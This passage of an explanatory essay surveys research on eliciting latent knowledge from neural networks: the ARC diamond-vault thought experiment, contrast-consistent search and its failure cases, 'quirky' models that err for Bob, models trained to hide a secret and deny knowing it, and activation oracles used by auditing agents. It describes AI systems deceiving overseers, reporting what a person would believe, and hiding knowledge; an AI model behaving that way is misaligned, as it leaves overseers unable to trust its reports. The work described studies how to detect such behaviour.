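How strongly agreement between models supports an answer depends on these shared errors. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, their shared answer is right only 80% of the time, the same as for one model alone.

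### Interpreting the model to learn about the world

Posner and colleagues hold that interpretability is about the model and not the world, and the proof that observations fit infinitely many representations supports their view. They don't expect the current form of causal representation learning, the field that produced the proofs about hidden causes, to solve the problem, because it has succeeded largely on synthetic data.

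They propose training networks to build a library of reusable mechanisms. A penalty on complexity would keep the library small, and the network would have to explain many different systems by combining the same mechanisms. No existing system does all of this. They concede that ordinary predictive models might acquire some of these abilities from scaling up alone.

The best reply is that a network can tell us about the world even if none of its parts corresponds to anything in the world. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the grades of Portuguese school students. In a simple linear model, each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in mathematics, so that coefficient describes a pattern among the students. A neural network that uses all the available information about them has a smaller squared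 error (8.9 against 16.0), but none of its individual weights describes anything about the students.

A researcher can still question the whole network. If m(X) is its prediction for a student with attributes X, and it predicts well, then:

average of m(X) among students with language grade x ≈ average mathematics grade of those students

The right side is a fact about students. Freiesleben and colleagues show how to estimate the uncertainty in such answers. The average has to be over realistic students, because if the researcher changed only the language grade, the network might receive combinations of values that no real student has, and its outputs would then describe only the network.

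In this reply, Freiesleben and colleagues concede a good deal to Posner and colleagues. They consider it hopeless to learn about the world by analysing a network's individual parts. That seems too strong, since features inside Pleiades led Goodfire to test fragment lengths, although the features only suggested what to test. Without further assumptions, the network's answers also reveal associations, not causes. A researcher can learn how well students with better language grades do in mathematics, but not whether teaching them more Portuguese would improve their mathematics.

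With data from an experiment, the same method can answer causal questions. A researcher could set a barometer's needle by coin toss every morning for years, then train a network to forecast storms from the records. If the network predicted well, its average forecast would be about the same whether the needle was up or down. The researcher could learn from this that the needle doesn't cause storms, without finding a representation of air pressure in the network.

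## What the cases show about eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report information it may have about things its users can't observe. Users can check a storm forecast by waiting a day, but they won't be able to check the answers to some questions they will want to ask AI systems. Researchers have extracted some knowledge from networks for chess, proteins and disease, which gives some hope for ELK, but those cases were easier in several ways.

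### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, receives camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

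The footage might look normal even though the diamond is gone. A thief could have replaced it with a fake, for example, or tampered with the camera. To predict the footage accurately, the predictor would probably have to represent the theft, but people who see only the footage would not know about it.

The researchers therefore add a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence and hope it will also answer honestly when people can't tell what happened.

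Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result from this training. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The "human simulator" infers what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer. The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond.

| Scene | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
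|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label only the first two kinds of scene correctly, and the reporters give identical answers on those, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. Mistakes in the labels can make training favour the human simulator. If 1,000 training scenes include ten fakes that fooled the labellers, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990.

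### Attempts to separate the reporters

One remedy is to have someone plan a theft and then label the scene, since the planner knows about tricks that an observer would miss. But a reporter could match these labels by simulating a very careful observer who checks for every trick people can think of. Such a reporter would still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody understands.

AI assistants could teach people the physics first. Christiano and colleagues object that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent is the usual algorithm for training networks. They suggest that a future version of AlphaFold might cost much less to train than a system that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. People would then have accurate predictions long before they had explanations.

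The predictor might also have no concept of a diamond. If it represents the vault as a list of what is at each position in space, the reporter has to identify which arrangements count as a diamond in the room. That translation is fairly easy, but the predictor's concepts could be much further from human ones. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching a model's concepts to human ones "ontology identification", and most of their report is about it.

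They also consider penalties that might favour the direct translator. A penalty on complexity might count against the human simulator, which has to contain a model of how people reason. But that model doesn't grow with the predictor, while the direct translator may keep getting more complex. They find a penalty on computing time more promising, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

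The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new ideas. One strategy in *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations with identical footage. In one situation the diamond is safe, and in the other a hacked camera hides its theft. The human simulator must give the same answer to both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by responding to another hidden detail, such as the temperature of the vault.

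Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal once they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. No number of successes in biology or chess could show that a method meets that standard, but the successes can indicate how often knowledge is organised in networks in ways people can understand.

### Microscope AI

An older proposal would avoid building systems like the vault's at all. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes the idea of a "microscope AI" from Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. People would train a network to predict data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and decide for themselves how to act on it. Olah's example is Google Translate. People normally use only its translations, but interpretability tools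 would give them access to all the knowledge of languages inside it.

This would remove one danger in the vault example, because a microscope AI doesn't choose actions and so doesn't search for plans that look good on camera. But its users would still have to match the network's features to things in the world, which is again the problem of ontology identification.

Olah thought that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive with agents, which act on their own. He also expected networks to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, and harder beyond it as their concepts became "alien". Researchers recognised fewer concepts in the deeper layers of the chess networks, which partly fits his expectation but is weak evidence for alien concepts.

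Goodfire's search for an Alzheimer's marker inside Pleiades is close to what Olah had in mind, although the microscope only suggested what to test.

### The argument from chess

The study in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's unlabelled concepts is probably the best reason for optimism about ELK. It suggests that a superhuman network can contain useful concepts that researchers can find without knowing what they are looking for, and that people can at least partly learn. If this works in chess, it might also work for a predictor that has information about a theft.

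The AlphaZero researchers could check whether each idea helped a weaker version of the model, because the stronger version supplied trustworthy answers. Biologists can likewise check a finding by editing DNA or testing a marker on new patients. But someone who finds a feature that might mean "the diamond is safe" has no trustworthy answers for the scenes that matter, and a wrong feature could pass every test on the other scenes.

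The scientific networks also had little reason to learn what people believe. AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games, and BPNet learned from laboratory measurements. A reporter learns from human judgements, so it can do well in training by imitating them, even if nobody intends to deceive anyone. The closest scientific parallel is the network trained on research abstracts. Its rankings may have reflected researchers' choices more than the quality of the materials.

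Unlike narrow networks such as protein models, a language model also has to represent what different people think, because its training text includes the opinions of experts, cranks and fictional characters. Someone searching its activations may mistake any of those opinions for the model's own knowledge. A capable agent might even have reasons to hide what it knows, whereas none of the scientific networks did.

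The cases also differ from ELK in what the researchers wanted to know. Most scientific findings are general patterns, such as the glycine at every third position in collagen, and a researcher can test a pattern on thousands of examples. ELK concerns a fact about one situation, such as whether a particular diamond is in a particular room. A feature that is right about thousands of ordinary scenes may be wrong about the one scene where somebody has tampered with the camera. Goodfire's explanations of individual genetic variants are more like ELK in this respect, and most of them have not been tested yet.

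Finally, published cases are a biased sample. If 50 teams searched a network for new knowledge and only the five that found something published, a reader would see only successes, although the method worked a tenth of the time. Nobody knows the actual success rate, so the cases show that extraction is possible but not how reliable it is.

### Looking for truth without labels

Experiments on language models address the problem more directly. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a model's representation of truth without training the probe on answers labeled true or false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

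For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they gave the model one text that ended with "Yes" and another that ended with "No". They subtracted the average activation for each ending, so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word. The probe then assigned each text a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), and training reduced this loss:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

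The first part of the loss is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues picked the end that gave the higher accuracy. On ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

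Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were barely affected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. ELK requires a probe that stays accurate when the model's output gets worse, as this one did, though the result comes from a single model and a mild form of error.

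### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, suppose a probe gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the rest. Both parts of the loss are then zero, the best possible score, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

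The proof doesn't show whether a linear probe would ever learn such a property. To find out, Farquhar and colleagues added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts about whether film reviews were positive. On the language model Chinchilla, CCS and two other methods that use no labels fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

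They then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice, whose opinion of each review, positive or negative, was random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's actual sentiment. In a subtler version, earlier examples in the prompt showed that Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, then predicted her wrong answers about new companies, while the other two methods mostly predicted the correct ones.

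Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could predict Alice's stated opinion by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in it matched the one at the end of the prompt. The probes may therefore not have represented her beliefs. Either way, they had not found the model's knowledge about the review.

Probes trained with correct labels did well throughout, so the knowledge was still in the model. It was hard to pick out without labels, much as Locatello and colleagues' networks could not identify the true factors behind a set of pictures. Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have the same problem. A person's beliefs are usually consistent with each other, so more consistency tests won't separate the model's knowledge from its representation of what somebody else believes.

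### Models that are wrong for Bob

Labels on easy questions may be enough if the probe generalises well. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In arithmetic, for example, the error was to add one to the first digit of the sum, so with Bob in the prompt a model accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 23 + 45 = 68.

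The researchers trained 96 such models on 12 kinds of question, then trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe could succeed in training by tracking either the truth or the answer the model was about to give, which are the same for Alice but not for Bob.

They measured success as a share of the gap between two reference probes. The lower reference had learned Bob's answers, and the upper one had learned the correct answers from Alice's prompts:

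gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − lower AUROC) / (upper AUROC − lower AUROC)

The references scored 0.53 and 0.87 on average, and the best probe scored 0.79, which recovers about three quarters of the gap.

| Method | Training questions | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of answers, with labels | Alice's easy ones | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| CCS | All | 15% |

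When the probes trained on Alice's questions of every difficulty, the best one recovered 89%, so the models mostly still represented the right answer even while they gave Bob the wrong one. CCS needs no labels, so it could train on every question, including those whose answers people might not know, but it did worse when it did.

Probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's answer. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the probe on the best layer. They could choose this layer without labels from Bob's prompts.

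They also trained an alarm on the probes' outputs for Alice's easy questions, so that it would flag prompts where the outputs looked unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Because an alarm like this doesn't try to recover the right answer, it could warn the vault's owners that something was wrong but not tell them what had happened to the diamond.

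These results are encouraging, but the experiment leaves out the human simulator, a probe that has learned what an ordinary person would believe. Such a probe might agree with the truth on every easy question and fail on a hard one. Bob's errors also followed simple rules, and the researchers added them to models that had probably already learned the right answers. A model trained on people's mistakes from the start might represent the truth less clearly.

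### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One kind hinted at a secret word, such as "gold", without stating it. Another followed instructions hidden in a code, and a third gave advice suited to the user's gender while claiming not to know it. A smaller language model, the auditor, tried to guess each secret using different tools.

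Tools that read the activations usually helped reveal the secret. One of them, the logit lens, uses the activations at a middle layer to compute which words the model would produce if it stopped there. When the model refused to state the user's gender, the logit lens could surface words associated with women. The same tools helped little or not at all when Cywiński and colleagues applied them to models without the secret, so the signal came from the training.

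But the best methods had the model finish a reply that the researchers had started, such as "My secret is:", which didn't require looking inside the model. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender. They worked less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word.

Reading the activations was less effective partly because a model can refuse to answer a question about a secret without recalling it. The secret may be stored in the weights but absent from the activations at that moment. A researcher would do better to study the model while it does something that requires the secret, such as giving a hint.

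Planted secrets can also be unrealistically easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of model almost entirely on examples related to the secret, which biased the activations toward the secret even when it wasn't relevant. They later added ten times as many unrelated examples. Secrets that arise during ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to find than any of these planted ones.

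### Putting activations into words

Newer methods train a language model to act as the reporter. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took a copy of a model and trained it to answer questions about the original's activations. They insert each activation v into the copy, called the oracle, at a placeholder in the question:

h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

Here h is the oracle's own activation at that position. The formula rescales v to the same length as h, because an unusually large activation could overwhelm the oracle and an unusually small one could have little effect on it.

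The oracle trained on about a million examples, which included questions about instructions the original model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the text that produced the activations. It was then tested on uncovering the secrets in Cywiński and colleagues' models, although it had never trained on activations from a model with a secret. It guessed the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On the coded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. It matched or beat the best text-only methods on two of the three kinds of secret.

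A correct answer doesn't prove that the oracle read what the model had worked out. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and uses that text to answer. Such an oracle would resemble the human simulator, because it would draw its own conclusions from the model's input. Text inversion could explain success on many ordinary questions, but it can't fully explain the success with secret words, since those words did not appear in the text.

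Wrong or missing answers are hard to interpret too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and the oracle being able to put it into words, and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. So the predictor may still have represented a theft even if the oracle doesn't mention one.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two networks together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The score improves as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. This works like a sparse autoencoder, with text in place of the list of features, and it doesn't require people to label what the activations mean.

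A good match shows that the text preserves information about the activation, but not that the text is true when its words have their ordinary meanings. The two networks could develop a code in which "harbour" stands for something unrelated to harbours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked some findings about Anthropic's Claude models with independent methods. They also gave the technique to AI agents tasked with finding out what was wrong with a model that had been deliberately trained to behave in ways its developers would not want. These agents did better than agents without the technique, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

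This is good evidence that the descriptions are useful. But the researchers knew what was wrong with the test model, so they could check the agents' answers, which nobody could do for a model with an unknown flaw. Barez and colleagues think it is still unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

### Discoveries that arrive as outputs

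Some discoveries don't require anyone to read activations, because the AI system produces something that people can check. If a system writes a mathematical proof in a formal proof language, for example, a computer can verify every step, so nobody has to trust the system or understand how it found the proof.

*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) describes how about 950 AI agents searched a huge DNA database and found a system that resembles the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Researchers don't yet know what the system does, but they can study it in a laboratory like any other enzyme system, and the agents' activations may not help much.

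Discoveries of this kind support Olah's doubt that microscopes could compete with agents. When people can check an output with reasonable effort, checking it is usually better than interpreting the system that produced it. Interpreting the system is more useful when there are too many candidates to test, as with the thousands of possible measures in the Alzheimer's study, or when a correct answer might rest on a bad reason, as one of the Molecular Transformer's did.

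Probes may be most valuable when nobody can check the output, which is the situation ELK is about. Mallen and colleagues note that a probe can help there even if it is less accurate than the model's own answers, as long as the two make different mistakes. Suppose a model gets 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong, a probe gets 20% wrong, and their errors are independent. They agree on 77% of questions, and only about 1.3% of those shared answers are wrong. The other 23% include four out of every five of the model's mistakes, so people know where to look more closely. But if both the model and the probe have learned to predict what a person watching the camera would believe, both will classify the fake diamond as real.
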